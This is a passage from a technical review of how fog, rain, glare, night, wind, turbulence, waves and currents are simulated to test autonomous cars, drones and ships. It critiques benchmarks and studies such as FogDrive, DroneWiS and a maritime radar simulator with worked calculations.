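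There is another difference between the shortcut and the physics. The expression exp(−2ad) gives the energy of the returning light, not the share of points that remain. A lidar reports a point whenever the echo is strong enough, and the echo also weakens with the square of the distance. If the lidar can just detect a dark car at distance D in clear air, its limit R in fog satisfies

R × exp(aR) = D

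With D = 120 m and a = 0.01, R is about 64 m. The lidar would keep nearly all the car's points at 50 m and lose them all at 100 m, where it might still detect a reflective road sign. Random deletion instead removes 39% of the points at 50 m and leaves a thin outline of the car at 100 m. It also chooses the points to delete afresh for each scan, so tracking software can fill the gaps from one scan to the next more easily than in real fog.

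Fog also creates false points, because droplets close to the sensor reflect some of the pulse back and the lidar may report them as an object. Panwar's team and Mohamed and Huang both use a model by Hahner and colleagues that compares two echoes for each beam, one from the fog and one from the object behind it. If the fog's echo is stronger, the program moves the point close to the sensor. Otherwise the point stays in place but loses brightness. The shortcut used by Lambertenghi and colleagues adds random false points at close range. Without false points, a test can show whether a vehicle misses real obstacles in fog, but not whether it brakes for nonexistent ones.

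Rain models alter sensor data in similar ways. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) simulated rain at rates from 5 to 40 mm per hour using a program called LISA. Given a rain rate, LISA removes some lidar points, adds noise to the distances of others and inserts reflections from drops.

### Camera models for fog and light

The usual model for fog in an image mixes the original scene with the light that the fog itself scatters towards the camera:

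I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−ad)

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. Light from the object travels only one way, so there is no factor of 2. At a visibility of 100 m (a = 0.03), t is 0.22 for objects 50 m away. If the fog has a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a car of brightness 0.1 at that distance appears as 0.64 and a road of brightness 0.3 as 0.69, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.04.

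The program needs a distance for every pixel, which few recordings contain. When Mohamed and Huang tried to fill in the distances from lidar data, parts of the sky were assigned distances of 40 to 50 m, which would have left the far distance clearer than the foreground, so they estimated distances from the image instead. They also found that taking A from a clear blue sky produces blue fog. In more than 2,000 real daytime photographs of fog, the average red, green and blue values were nearly equal. A single value of A makes less sense at night, when fog glows around each lamp and is dark elsewhere.

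Other lighting effects need only short formulas.

- **Exposure.** Multiply every pixel by g and cut off values above 1. With g = 2, pixels of 0.6 and 0.8 both become 1, and no later processing can separate them.
- **Contrast.** Replace I with m + c(I − m), where m is the image's average brightness and c lies between 0 and 1. This weakens near and far objects equally, so it is a poor substitute for fog.
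- **Glare.** Add a patch of light that is brightest at the sun and fades outwards, then cut off values above 1. Realistic flare, with its streaks and ghost images, is harder, and *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) credits a dataset called Flare7K++ with improving it.
- **Drops on the lens.** Choose a rounded area, replace it with a blurred and distorted copy of the scene, and blend the edges. The drop should stay in place or slide slowly over many frames. If it jumps to a new position in every frame, software can average it away.

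A darkened daytime image differs from a real night image partly because it has too little noise. Light arrives as separate photons, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight varies by about 100, or 1%. At night it might collect 100 and vary by about 10, or 10%. Dividing the daytime image by 100 also divides its noise by 100, so the variation stays at 1% instead of rising to 10%.

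The light also comes from different places at night. Headlamps may light a pedestrian's legs and leave the rest of the body dark, while oncoming headlamps dazzle the camera. The camera may compensate for the darkness with a longer exposure. At 15 m/s, a car moves half a metre during a 1/30-second exposure, which blurs nearby objects.

Testing a sudden change of light requires a sequence of images. When a car leaves a tunnel, the camera's exposure is still set for the dark. If the camera takes half a second to adjust, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m with washed-out images. A tester can imitate this by starting with a high g and lowering it to 1 over half a second.

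### Four sources of bad weather

| Source | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited images or point clouds | Exact and repeatable | Real scenes, simplified weather, no feedback from the vehicle's actions | Low |
| Simulated scenes | Exact, including traffic and the sun's position | Simplified scenes, sensors and weather, but feedback is possible | Moderate |
| Weather chambers | Good control of fog density or rain rate | Real water and real sensors in a short, artificial scene | High |
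| Recorded bad weather | Very little | Highest | High to collect, low to reuse |

Recordings of real weather are scarce and hard to compare. Panwar and colleagues point out that light and traffic change when fog arrives, that a recording team can measure the fog's density but not choose it, and that there is usually no fog-free recording of the same scene. Fewer people are out in fog, so there are fewer cars and pedestrians to detect. Mohamed and Huang could assemble only 1,140 real foggy images for one part of their study, compared with 270,000 synthetic ones for training.

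Testers can control the density of fog in a chamber, but the chamber's length limits the distance they can test. One lidar model that Mohamed and Huang describe reproduces measurements from a chamber 30 m long. Because attenuation depends on the attenuation coefficient a (per metre) times the distance d, 30 m of fog with a = 0.1 weakens light as much as 100 m of fog with a = 0.03. But a car at 30 m is hit by about 11 times as many laser beams as one at 100 m, and the denser fog produces stronger false echoes near the sensor. Testers therefore still need a model to apply chamber results to a road.

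Simulators remove the limit on distance, but their physics is simpler. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) list some weaknesses of the CARLA simulator: its images are not photorealistic, its weather effects are notably simplified, and its cameras give fairly sharp pictures even at high speed.

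### Ready-made sets of corruptions

Many researchers use published collections of sensor data edits, called corruption benchmarks, to compare programs under the same conditions. 3D-Corruptions-AD includes snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight for lidar, along with noise and missing regions. MultiCorrupt is for software that combines cameras and lidar, and includes fog, snow, missing beams and misaligned sensors. Robo3D is a similar collection for lidar.

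Two versions of the same weather effect can differ greatly. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied several versions of each kind of weather to a recording of 640 lidar scans from one street and counted how many of the original detections remained. The table gives averages over all severity levels.

| Weather | 3D-Corruptions-AD | MultiCorrupt | The team's simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 95% | 88% | 77% |
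| Rain | 96% | – | 91% |
| Snow | 96% in one model, 35% in another | 43% | 89% |

The two snow models from 3D-Corruptions-AD would lead to opposite conclusions about the same software, but the comparison does not show which is closer to real snow. A report that a vehicle "passed the snow test" therefore means little unless it specifies the snow model and its settings.

### FogDrive, a recent benchmark

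Panwar and colleagues built the FogDrive dataset in CARLA to compare the same scenes at several fog densities. The dataset has 132,996 frames from 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, half by day and half by night. Each scene comes in a clear version and three foggy versions, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. The simulated car carries four cameras, a lidar and a forward-facing radar.

The team trained a program to detect vehicles in camera images and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the program finds more vehicles and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one closely enough.

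| Program | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| The same, after a 2009 method has removed fog from the image | – | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Trained on the same density of fog | – | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The program trained on clear images mostly failed by missing vehicles. It found 62% of them in clear air but 25% when visibility was 50 m, while the share of its detections that were correct fell only from 81% to 69%.

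The foggy training images came from the same formula as the test images, so the last row doesn't show how well the program would perform in real fog. The fog-trained program also scored higher in moderate fog (0.72) than the clear-trained program did in clear air (0.69). Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog hides distracting background while the labelled vehicles, all within 100 m, stay visible. Random variation between training runs may also have contributed.

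Fog affected lidar differently, by shortening its range. At a visibility of 50 m, the simulated lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 m. A lidar program trained on light fog scored 0.91 in light fog and 0.76 in dense fog, but the team counted only objects within 40 m and picked the version of the program that did best on each test set. The scores are therefore somewhat inflated and not directly comparable with the camera's.

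Adding radar to the camera and lidar raised the score by about 0.01 at every density. The team added no fog to the radar data, for the physical reasons given earlier, so the experiment assumes rather than tests that radar works in fog. FogDrive also has no pedestrians or cyclists.

### Does synthetic weather predict real performance?

The most direct evidence concerns cameras. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested many programs that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The programs had been trained on images taken in good conditions. The team scored them on 15 synthetic corruptions at the middle severity level and on ACDC, a set of real images of fog, night, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the scores lie on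 a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The team concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, though not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison and cites the positive correlations as a reason not to spend effort capturing real bad weather. That argument goes too far for fog, where a correlation of 0.35 means that scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog (0.35 squared).

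The way these corruptions are generated may explain the weakest results. The standard code creates fog by blending a cloudy pattern over the whole image, regardless of distance. Its "brightness" effect makes images brighter, so it does not simulate night. Fog that accounts for distance, as in FogDrive, might do better, but this study did not test it.

Even a high correlation does not measure the size of the loss. If every program scored 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the correlation would still be perfect. The average correlation of 0.76 may also arise partly because better programs tend to do better on everything. Synthetic weather is therefore more useful for choosing between two programs than for deciding whether either is safe in a snowstorm.

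How real an image looks to people is also a poor guide. The synthetic snow with the correlation of 0.87 looks quite different from real snow. In FogDrive, the fog-removal method that restored images most faithfully gave no better detection than the much cruder one from 2009. This weakens one piece of evidence for Mohamed and Huang's fog, that people preferred it to an older method in 93% of 440 comparisons.

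Mohamed and Huang also trained detectors on their synthetic fog and then on real fog. With the usual training settings, this gave worse results in real fog than training on real fog alone. When they increased the learning rate tenfold, adding the synthetic fog improved results by up to 0.012 on the same 0-to-1 scale. They ran each setting only once and tested on roughly 170 images, so the gain could be chance.

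For lidar, *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports strong statistical agreement between real and generated data for rain and snow, and improved detection after training on the generated data. Neither result shows that a program that fails in generated rain will also fail in real rain. A tester could check this by running the same programs on real and generated data and comparing the distances at which they stop detecting a car.

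### Combining conditions

Low sun on a wet road shows why testing one condition at a time can mislead. Vassilev and colleagues calculate a car's stopping distance in metres as

sr/3.6 + s²/(250f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of 1 second, the car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on very slippery wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Suppose its camera normally recognises a stop sign at 60 m, but only at 40 m against low sun.

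| Condition | Sign recognised at | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, high sun | 60 m | 26 m | Stops in time |
| Dry road, low sun | 40 m | 26 m | Stops in time |
| Wet road, overcast | 60 m | 51 m | Stops in time |
| Wet road, low sun | 40 m | 51 m | Passes the sign |

The car passes each test alone but fails when the two conditions are combined. The result in the last row would probably be worse on a real road, because a wet surface reflects low sun into the camera. It also reflects laser pulses away from the lidar, so the lidar records fewer points from the road.

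Vassilev and colleagues tested how well five detection programs recognized a stop sign under combinations of weather, lighting and obstruction in the CARLA simulator. They set cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction to three levels each and added four degrees of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A run was acceptable if the programs' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign and did not fall below 0.75 afterward. Of the weather settings, fog and low sun impaired detection the most, especially together. However, the team used the dry-road distance of 25.55 m even in heavy rain, so the limit was too lenient for wet roads.

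Testers also need to compare results under combined conditions with results under each condition alone. In one run, at night in heavy rain with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and passed 0.75 only about 12.5 m from the sign. With the same ambulance in clear daytime weather, confidence passed 0.75 at about 13.5 m. The ambulance caused most of the delay. The night rain added about a metre and the temporary drop, so the first run alone would make the rain's effect look more severe than it was.

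Some combinations of settings cannot occur in reality. The night run had heavy rain and no clouds, and another run, meant to test severe glare, had the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. Testers can avoid these cases by linking the settings, for example by requiring cloud whenever it rains. Even so, the number of scenarios grows quickly, and using five levels per setting instead of three would have meant 12,500 runs. Vassilev and colleagues recommend random sampling, or a search guided by the conditions that have already caused problems.

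### Weather that changes during a test

Software that tracks other vehicles and predicts their paths uses earlier scans as well as the latest one, so the order of disturbances matters. Delecki and colleagues therefore applied their rain step by step through recorded 20-second scenes. A single rainy scan would not have shown whether the software lost track of a car or found it again.

A vehicle also has to react when conditions change. A car that travels at 20 m/s, reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 53 m to stop. If it drives into a fog bank where its camera and lidar can detect obstacles no more than 50 m ahead, it is going too fast to stop in time. The same car starting the test inside the fog at 10 m/s needs only about 18 m and passes. To find the problem, the tester has to start the car in clear air and raise the attenuation coefficient for all its sensors at once as it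 drives into the fog.

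## Wind, waves and current acting on the vehicle

Wind, waves and current push the vehicle itself, unlike fog and glare. To test their effect in simulation, engineers add this push to the equations that predict how the vehicle moves.

### Forces on the vehicle and its sensors

For motion along one line, the equation is Newton's second law:

mass × acceleration = force from the motors − drag + disturbance

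A ship also slides sideways and turns. Menges and Rasheed (2022), in *An environmental disturbance observer framework for autonomous surface vessels*, therefore use a version that covers three motions:

M dν/dt + D(ν)ν + C(ν)ν = τ + τ_d

Here ν contains the ship's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. M describes its mass, D the resistance of the water, and C the extra forces that appear when a moving ship turns. The thrusters supply τ, and τ_d is the sum of the forces from wind, waves and current.

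A control program can estimate τ_d by comparing the ship's actual motion with the motion the equation predicts in calm conditions. Menges and Rasheed simulated such an estimator for milliAmpere, a small driverless ferry in Norway. The estimator stayed fairly accurate when the program's figures for the ferry were wrong by less than 10%, but was useless when they were wrong by 30%. Passengers and cargo change a ferry's mass, so a tester should vary the load as well as the weather.

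The same forces also move the vehicle's sensors. A hovering drone has to lean into the wind, and the tangent of its tilt angle equals the acceleration the wind would cause divided by gravitational acceleration. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) estimates that an 8 m/s wind accelerates a 27-gram drone at about 8 m/s² and a 0.83-kilogram racing drone at about 0.5 m/s². The small drone would have to tilt about 39 degrees and the racing drone about 3. If the small drone faces the wind, a forward-facing camera fixed to its frame would point steeply toward the ground.

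Even a small tilt of a ship can cause a large error in distances estimated from its camera. Suppose software estimates the distance to a boat from the boat's angle below the horizontal. For a camera 15 m above the water and a boat 500 m away, that angle is about 1.7 degrees. If the ship pitches by 1 degree and the software does not correct for it, the boat seems to be about 320 m or 1,200 m away, depending on the direction of the pitch. A simulation that pushes the ship but keeps its camera level would not reproduce this error.

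### Mean wind and gusts

Simulators usually treat wind as a steady or slowly changing mean plus gusts, as *Guiding vector field-based guidance under wind disturbances applied to a tailsitter UAV* (2026) does for a drone that takes off standing on its tail. The usual formula for the force is

F = ½ρCAv²

where ρ is the density of the air, C a drag coefficient that depends on the vehicle's shape, A its frontal area and v its speed relative to the air. A rise in v from 10 to 15 m/s multiplies the force by 1.5², or 2.25.

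Because v is relative to the air, it depends on the vehicle's own speed as well as the wind's. A drone moving at 10 m/s over the ground has a v of 15 m/s in a 5 m/s headwind and 5 m/s in an equal tailwind, so the force is nine times greater in the headwind. Gusts also raise the average force, because force grows with the square of v. If the wind spends half its time at 5 m/s and half at 15 m/s, the average force on a stationary vehicle is 25% greater than in a steady wind of 10 m/s.

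In Huang's simulator, drag is proportional to v rather than v², which can describe spinning rotors fairly well at moderate speeds. A rise from 10 to 15 m/s then multiplies the force by only 1.5, so a tester extrapolating to stronger winds needs to know which law the simulator uses.

Wind also grows stronger with height. A common approximation is

U(z) = U_ref × (z/z_ref)^(1/7)

where U_ref is the wind speed at a reference height z_ref, often 10 m. If the wind is 8 m/s at 10 m, it is about 11 m/s at 100 m, where the force on a hovering drone is nearly twice as large. Near the ground the wind is weaker. In Huang's most detailed simulation, a nominal wind of 8 m/s averaged only about 5 m/s close to the height of 1 m where the drone hovered.

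For a single gust, aircraft engineers use a smooth bump known as the 1-cosine gust:

w(s) = (w_max/2) × [1 − cos(2πs/d)]

A gust with a peak speed of 6 m/s and a length of 20 m adds 3 m/s when the vehicle is 5 m into it, 6 m/s at 10 m and nothing at 20 m. At a relative air speed of 8 m/s, the gust lasts 2.5 seconds. A 5 m gust with the same peak lasts about 0.6 seconds, which may be too short to move a heavy drone far but long enough to destabilise a light one. Testers should therefore try several gust lengths as well as several peak speeds.

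### Turbulence models

Turbulence consists of many overlapping gusts. The Dryden model imitates it by filtering random numbers so that each gust resembles the previous one. For gusts along the direction of flight, a simple version is

new gust = a × old gust + σ√(1 − a²) × n, where a = exp(−VΔt/L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gusts, n is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, V is the air speed, Δt is the time step, and L is roughly the size of the eddies. Huang often used a mean wind of 8 m/s with 10% turbulence, so σ was 0.8 m/s, and set L to 10 m. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a is 0.92, so each gust is 92% of the previous one plus a random change of about 0.3 m/s.

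If a tester draws every gust independently, their forces mostly cancel out within a fraction of a second, and a heavy vehicle barely moves.

The von Kármán model fits measured turbulence better than the Dryden model but is harder to turn into a filter. The two differ most in fast gusts, where a tenfold rise in frequency reduces the power about 100-fold in the Dryden model but only about 46-fold in the von Kármán model. Neither model includes organised structures such as vortices or the sharp front edge of a squall.

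Huang tested how much these details matter by training controllers for the racing drone in five kinds of wind and flying each controller in all five. The most detailed wind came from a simulation of the airflow near the ground. He also tested two conventional controllers that needed no training. The table shows the main comparison, at a nominal 8 m/s, with 50 flights for each combination of controller and test wind.

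| Controller | Crash rate across the five test winds |
|---|---|
| Trained without wind | 6–10% |
| Trained on single gusts | 0–2% |
| Trained on statistical turbulence | 6–14% |
| Trained on turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts | 0–2% |
| Trained on simulated airflow | 0–4% |
| Conventional, with settings from the 27-gram drone | 0% in still air, 100% in every wind |
| Conventional, of another design, tuned for this drone | 0% |

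Huang concludes that training on single gusts worked best in every test wind, but his figures do not quite support this. The gust-trained controller crashed once in each of three winds where the controller trained with vortices had no crashes, and a difference of one crash in 50 could easily be chance. It is clearer that the kind of test wind made little difference to any one trained controller. The drone's weight and power mattered far more than the realism of the wind. In a companion study of the 27-gram drone, trained controllers crashed in 36% to 58% of flights in statistical turbulence at 8 m/s.

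The conventional controller always crashed, even in a 4 m/s wind. It lost control about 0.2 seconds after the start, while climbing to its hovering position. Huang blames settings meant for a drone one-thirtieth of the weight. The crash rate alone would therefore have been misleading, because it would have suggested that the drone could not fly in wind.

All these flights were simulated, and the program applied the wind at the drone's centre of mass. A real gust can hit one rotor or wing before another and twist the vehicle. *A Simulation Platform for Flapping-Wing Vehicles* (2026) notes that most simulation frameworks offer limited support for wind that varies over space and often apply wind uniformly to the whole vehicle.

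Some vehicles also plan around an estimate of the wind, so a tester can make that estimate wrong. *Towards Robust Optimization-Based Autonomous Dynamic Soaring with a Fixed-Wing UAV* (2025) does this for an aircraft that gains energy by flying between slow and fast layers of air. The planner kept its original wind estimate while the simulator changed the actual wind by up to 25% and added Dryden turbulence. A run passed if the aircraft completed eight cycles without its airspeed falling below 10 m/s.

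### Drone flights in stronger and stronger wind

*A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DroneReqValidator, which tests drone software against written requirements. A developer specifies the mission, the weather and the requirements. The platform then flies the drone in the AirSim simulator and reports any requirement the drone breaks. It can repeat the flight in stronger and stronger wind, up to a maximum the developer sets.

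The team used it to prepare for a search-and-rescue demonstration at a beach. One requirement limited drift to less than 10% in winds of 23 miles per hour or more. The simulated drone passed at 23 mph (about 10 m/s), but at 30 mph (about 13 m/s), where the square law gives 1.7 times the force, it blew into the lake. Agrawal and colleagues had expected some of their tests to fail and included them to check that the platform would detect the failures. The requirement is flawed because it sets no upper limit on the wind, so every drone will violate it in a strong enough storm.

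In another experiment, a drone flew circles at 6, 9 and 13 m/s, first without wind and then in winds of 10 and 18 m/s. Circles are a demanding test because the drone meets the wind from every side. To hold a ground speed of 13 m/s in an 18 m/s wind, it has to move through the air at 5 m/s when flying downwind and 31 m/s upwind. By the square law, the drag changes by a factor of about 38 within one lap.

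Agrawal and colleagues plot the flight paths, which lets developers see how the circle distorts as the wind rises. The wind a drone can handle depends on how fast it has to fly. A drone with a top airspeed of 20 m/s, for example, could fly the 9 m/s circle in a 10 m/s wind, because it needs at most 19 m/s, but not the 13 m/s circle, which needs up to 23 m/s. The team warns that the tests will miss some faults if the simulator's physics differ considerably from the real drone's.

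### Wind around buildings

In a city, the wind speeds up around walls and roof edges and turns along streets. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace*, simulated the wind over Shanghai and Beijing at heights of 60 to 340 m. They traced short drone flights from each point with and without the wind, using the same headings, and compared how close the drone came to buildings and terrain.

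Wind had little effect at the typical point but a large effect in a few places at lower heights, mainly where the drone already had little room and the wind changed sharply over a short distance. The average wind speed mattered less, so a tester who chose the windiest spots on a map would miss many of the places where wind pushes a drone towards a wall.

The wind data in that study had a 20 m grid, too coarse for a take-off between two houses. *DroneWiS* (Zhang and Agrawal, 2024) adds finer local wind to DroneReqValidator. DroneWiS divides a 3D model of the site into 1 m cubes and traces lines through each to check for obstacles. OpenFOAM, a fluid dynamics program, then calculates the wind in every empty cube. During the flight, the simulator looks up the wind at the drone's position and applies the matching force.

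In one test, a drone circled a tower in a gusty 10 m/s wind. It flew a smooth path with AirSim's standard wind, which ignores obstacles, but with DroneWiS it strayed further on the far side of the tower, where the airflow had split.

Another test imitated a crash reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2022, in which a drone took off between two buildings that sheltered it, then met strong wind higher up and blew off course. Zhang and Agrawal chose a site with two buildings of different heights and set a 20 m/s wind. The simulated drone climbed with little trouble until it reached the rooftops, where the wind pushed it away and it flew chaotically. With AirSim's standard wind, the drone was exposed to the full wind from takeoff and drifted along a smooth curve. A test with the standard wind would have missed the sudden change and the risk that a pilot on the ground measures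 a light breeze and decides it is safe to fly.

Zhang and Agrawal compared DroneWiS with AirSim but not with measured wind, and a more irregular path is not necessarily more realistic. *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) warns that engineers' choices in simulating urban wind can lead to wrong conclusions, and that field measurements are sparse. *A fast and automated approach for urban CFD simulations* (2025) sets out to check simulated city winds against weather station data, the kind of evidence DroneWiS needs.

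### Building a sea state

A real sea is a mixture of waves with different heights, periods and directions. A wave spectrum describes how much energy the sea has at each frequency. One common form of the Pierson–Moskowitz spectrum is

S(ω) = (5/16) × H² × ω_p⁴/ω⁵ × exp[−1.25(ω_p/ω)⁴]

The frequency ω is in radians per second, so a wave's period is 2π/ω. The spectrum peaks at ω_p, and H is the significant wave height, roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves.

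To produce a sea from the spectrum, a simulator divides the frequencies into narrow bands of width Δω and adds one regular wave for each band, with an amplitude of √(2S(ω)Δω) and a random starting point in its cycle. If H is 2 m and the peak period is 8 seconds, a band 0.05 rad/s wide at the peak gives a wave with an amplitude of about 0.21 m. Several dozen waves make an irregular surface. The tester also chooses a single direction for the waves or spreads them over a range of directions.

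The length of a run matters because the highest waves are rare. When the significant wave height is 2 m, the highest of 40 waves is typically about 2.7 m and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.7 m. A five-minute test in 8-second waves includes only about 40 waves, so a tester needs long runs or many short ones with different random starting points.

Some simulations do not use a spectrum. To test their estimator, Menges and Rasheed made the wind and wave forces rise and fall together in one regular cycle of about 6.3 seconds. This is enough to check whether an estimator can follow a changing force. But a controller that does well in this test could still do badly in a real sea, where the next wave may come sooner and be twice as high.

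### How a ship's speed changes the waves it meets

A ship sailing into the waves meets them more often than an anchored ship. In deep water, a wave with frequency ω travels at g/ω, where g is 9.81 m/s², and its length is 2πg/ω². At 0.6 rad/s, waves have a period of 10.5 seconds, a speed of about 16.4 m/s and a length of about 171 m. A ship heading into them at 10 m/s approaches each crest at 26.4 m/s, so it meets one every 171/26.4 = 6.5 seconds.

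The general formula for the encounter frequency is

ω_e = ω − (ω²V/g) × cos β

where V is the ship's speed and β is the angle between its heading and the direction in which the waves travel. In head seas, β is 180 degrees and the cosine is −1, so the frequency is 0.6 + 0.36 × 10/9.81, or about 0.97 rad/s.

| Ship | Encounter frequency | Time between waves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s into the waves | 0.97 rad/s | 6.5 s |
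| 5 m/s into the waves | 0.78 rad/s | 8.0 s |
| 10 m/s across the waves | 0.60 rad/s | 10.5 s |
| 10 m/s with the waves | 0.23 rad/s | 27 s |

The change in timing can be dangerous if it brings the waves close to the ship's natural roll frequency. Suppose a ship with a natural roll frequency of 0.97 rad/s meets the waves slightly off its bow, and its damping is 5% of the minimum that would prevent swinging. A regular push at 0.97 rad/s eventually makes it roll ten times as far as a steady push of the same strength. A regular push at 0.6 rad/s makes it roll only about 1.6 times as far. Waves from straight ahead can also make some ships roll heavily if the waves arrive at about twice the natural roll frequency.

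The steering program can have a similar problem. If it reacts to each swing of the bow but the rudder responds late, the correction may arrive when the bow is already swinging back and make the next swing larger. A tester who tries waves of every height at only one speed and heading may miss the combination that causes this.

### Current

The water exerts no drag on a boat drifting at the speed of a steady current, so a simulator should calculate drag from the boat's speed relative to the water. If it models the current as a constant force instead, it will keep pushing a boat that is already drifting with the current.

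To follow a straight line across a current, a boat has to point partly upstream, by about 21 degrees if it moves through the water at 1.4 m/s and the cross-current is 0.5 m/s. *Active Disturbance Rejection Control for Trajectory Tracking of a Seagoing USV* (van der Saag, Trevisan and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering program that did not allow for this. It kept a 2.5-metre boat aligned with its path, so only the small bow thruster could resist the sideways drift. In simulation, a 0.5 m/s current pushed that thruster to its limit, and the boat stayed to one side of its path.

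The team also simulated waves up to 2.5 m high, using a Pierson–Moskowitz spectrum. The waves barely increased the path error, which is surprising because the highest were as tall as the boat is long. Van der Saag and colleagues think their model underestimated how strongly waves push the boat, but they could not check this in rough water because the sea was relatively calm during their trials. Their new controller reduced the path error by 30–40% in simulation but by only 10–20% in the harbour and at sea, where safety also required wider turns.

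### A ship in rain, fog and waves

Bad weather usually affects a ship's sensors and its motion at the same time. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that includes both effects. The team, from Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, gave it separate settings from 0 to 10 for rain, fog and sea state.

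Rain and fog weaken the radar echo, which makes the measured position and speed of other ships less accurate. The error in distance is

σ_R = c/(2B√(2 × SNR))

where c is the speed of light, B the radar's bandwidth and SNR the strength of the echo divided by that of the noise. If weather weakens the echo by a factor of 100, the error grows tenfold. The simulator adds random errors of this size to the true positions and passes them to the collision-avoidance program.

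It also includes seabed maps of the ports of Houston and Los Angeles. The planner has to avoid water too shallow for the ship, and the local depth affects the calculated wave forces.

In the tests, a 175-metre container ship sailed at 10 m/s near Los Angeles. One ship crossed its path and another approached head-on from 7 km away.

| | Ideal | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | none | 50 mm/h | 100 mm/h |
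| Water in the air as fog | none | 0.25 g/m³ | 0.5 g/m³ |
| Significant wave height | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.5 m |
| Closest distance to crossing ship | 606 m | 607 m | 610 m |
| Closest distance to oncoming ship | 701 m | 784 m | 1,137 m |
| Speed error | 1.1 m/s | 1.1 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Heading error | 0.343° | 0.350° | 0.355° |

In severe weather, false alarms made the ship keep further away from other ships, so a requirement margin based on distance would have improved. The error in the other ships' estimated positions rose from about 0.1 m to about 60 m. The error in their estimated speeds rose from 0.02 m/s to about 15 m/s, which is more than their actual speed of 10 m/s. The collision warning switched on and off several times before the ships were close enough to need it, and the ship turned early, by up to 55 degrees instead of 31.5. Patil and colleagues point out that unnecessary turns like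 this could be dangerous in busy waters.

In severe weather, the closest distance to the oncoming ship fell to 771 m with a more powerful radar. With a weaker radar it was 1,089 m, slightly less than with the standard one, although the warnings switched on and off more often. The paper gives one result for each condition, so the small difference between the weaker and standard radars could be chance.

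If 60 m is the standard deviation of the radar's distance error, the formula implies that, at the standard radar's bandwidth of 20 MHz, the echo is about 130 times weaker than the noise. A real radar would probably fail to detect the other ship unless it could combine many echoes. Patil and colleagues describe no step that removes such weak targets, so their tests cover inaccurate detections better than missing ones.

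Rain, fog and waves also worsened together in every test, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the results. The heading error hardly changed, and 1.5 m waves are small for a ship of this size, so most of the change probably came from effects on the radar. The conclusion also mentions sensitivity to the shape of the seabed, but no reported test compares different seabeds.

### Finding operating limits

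To find an operating limit, a tester raises one condition until the vehicle fails, then tries values between the last pass and the first failure. The beach drone passed at 23 mph and failed at 30 mph, so the next test might use 26 or 27 mph. The tester should also specify what the limit measures, because a mean wind of 10 m/s at a height of 10 m may include gusts of 15 m/s. A pilot who mistakes a limit on mean wind for a limit on gusts will stay on the ground too often. The opposite mistake is more dangerous because the pilot may fly in gusts above the tested limit.

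Huang reports that trained controllers for the 27-gram drone reached a 50% crash rate at mean winds between 7.4 and 8.9 m/s. These wind speeds are useful for comparing controllers, but an operator would set the limit well below them. Even if 50 flights near the limit produced no crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Physical tests often use milder conditions than a vehicle may face in operation. In *A Self-Rotating Tri-Rotor UAV for Field of View Expansion and Autonomous Flight* (2026), a fan blew gusts of up to 4.8 m/s at a hovering drone. The drone moved by at most about 0.31 m and returned to its position within 12 seconds. The paper concludes that the drone is suitable for real-world operations, but wind force grows with the square of wind speed, so a 10 m/s wind would push the drone more than four times as hard as the strongest gust tested.

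Limits also need to account for how conditions interact. For a ship, a maximum wave height is of little use without the wave period, wave direction and ship speed, because a 2 m sea may be harmless at one encounter frequency and cause heavy rolling at another.

### Impossible seas

Random sampling can cover many such combinations, but drawing wind, wave height and period independently can produce seas that cannot exist. A wave breaks when its height exceeds about one-seventh of its length. In deep water, a wave with period T is about 1.56T² metres long, so a 5-second wave is 39 m long and cannot be much more than 5.5 m high. Independent draws could produce 6 m waves with a 5-second period.

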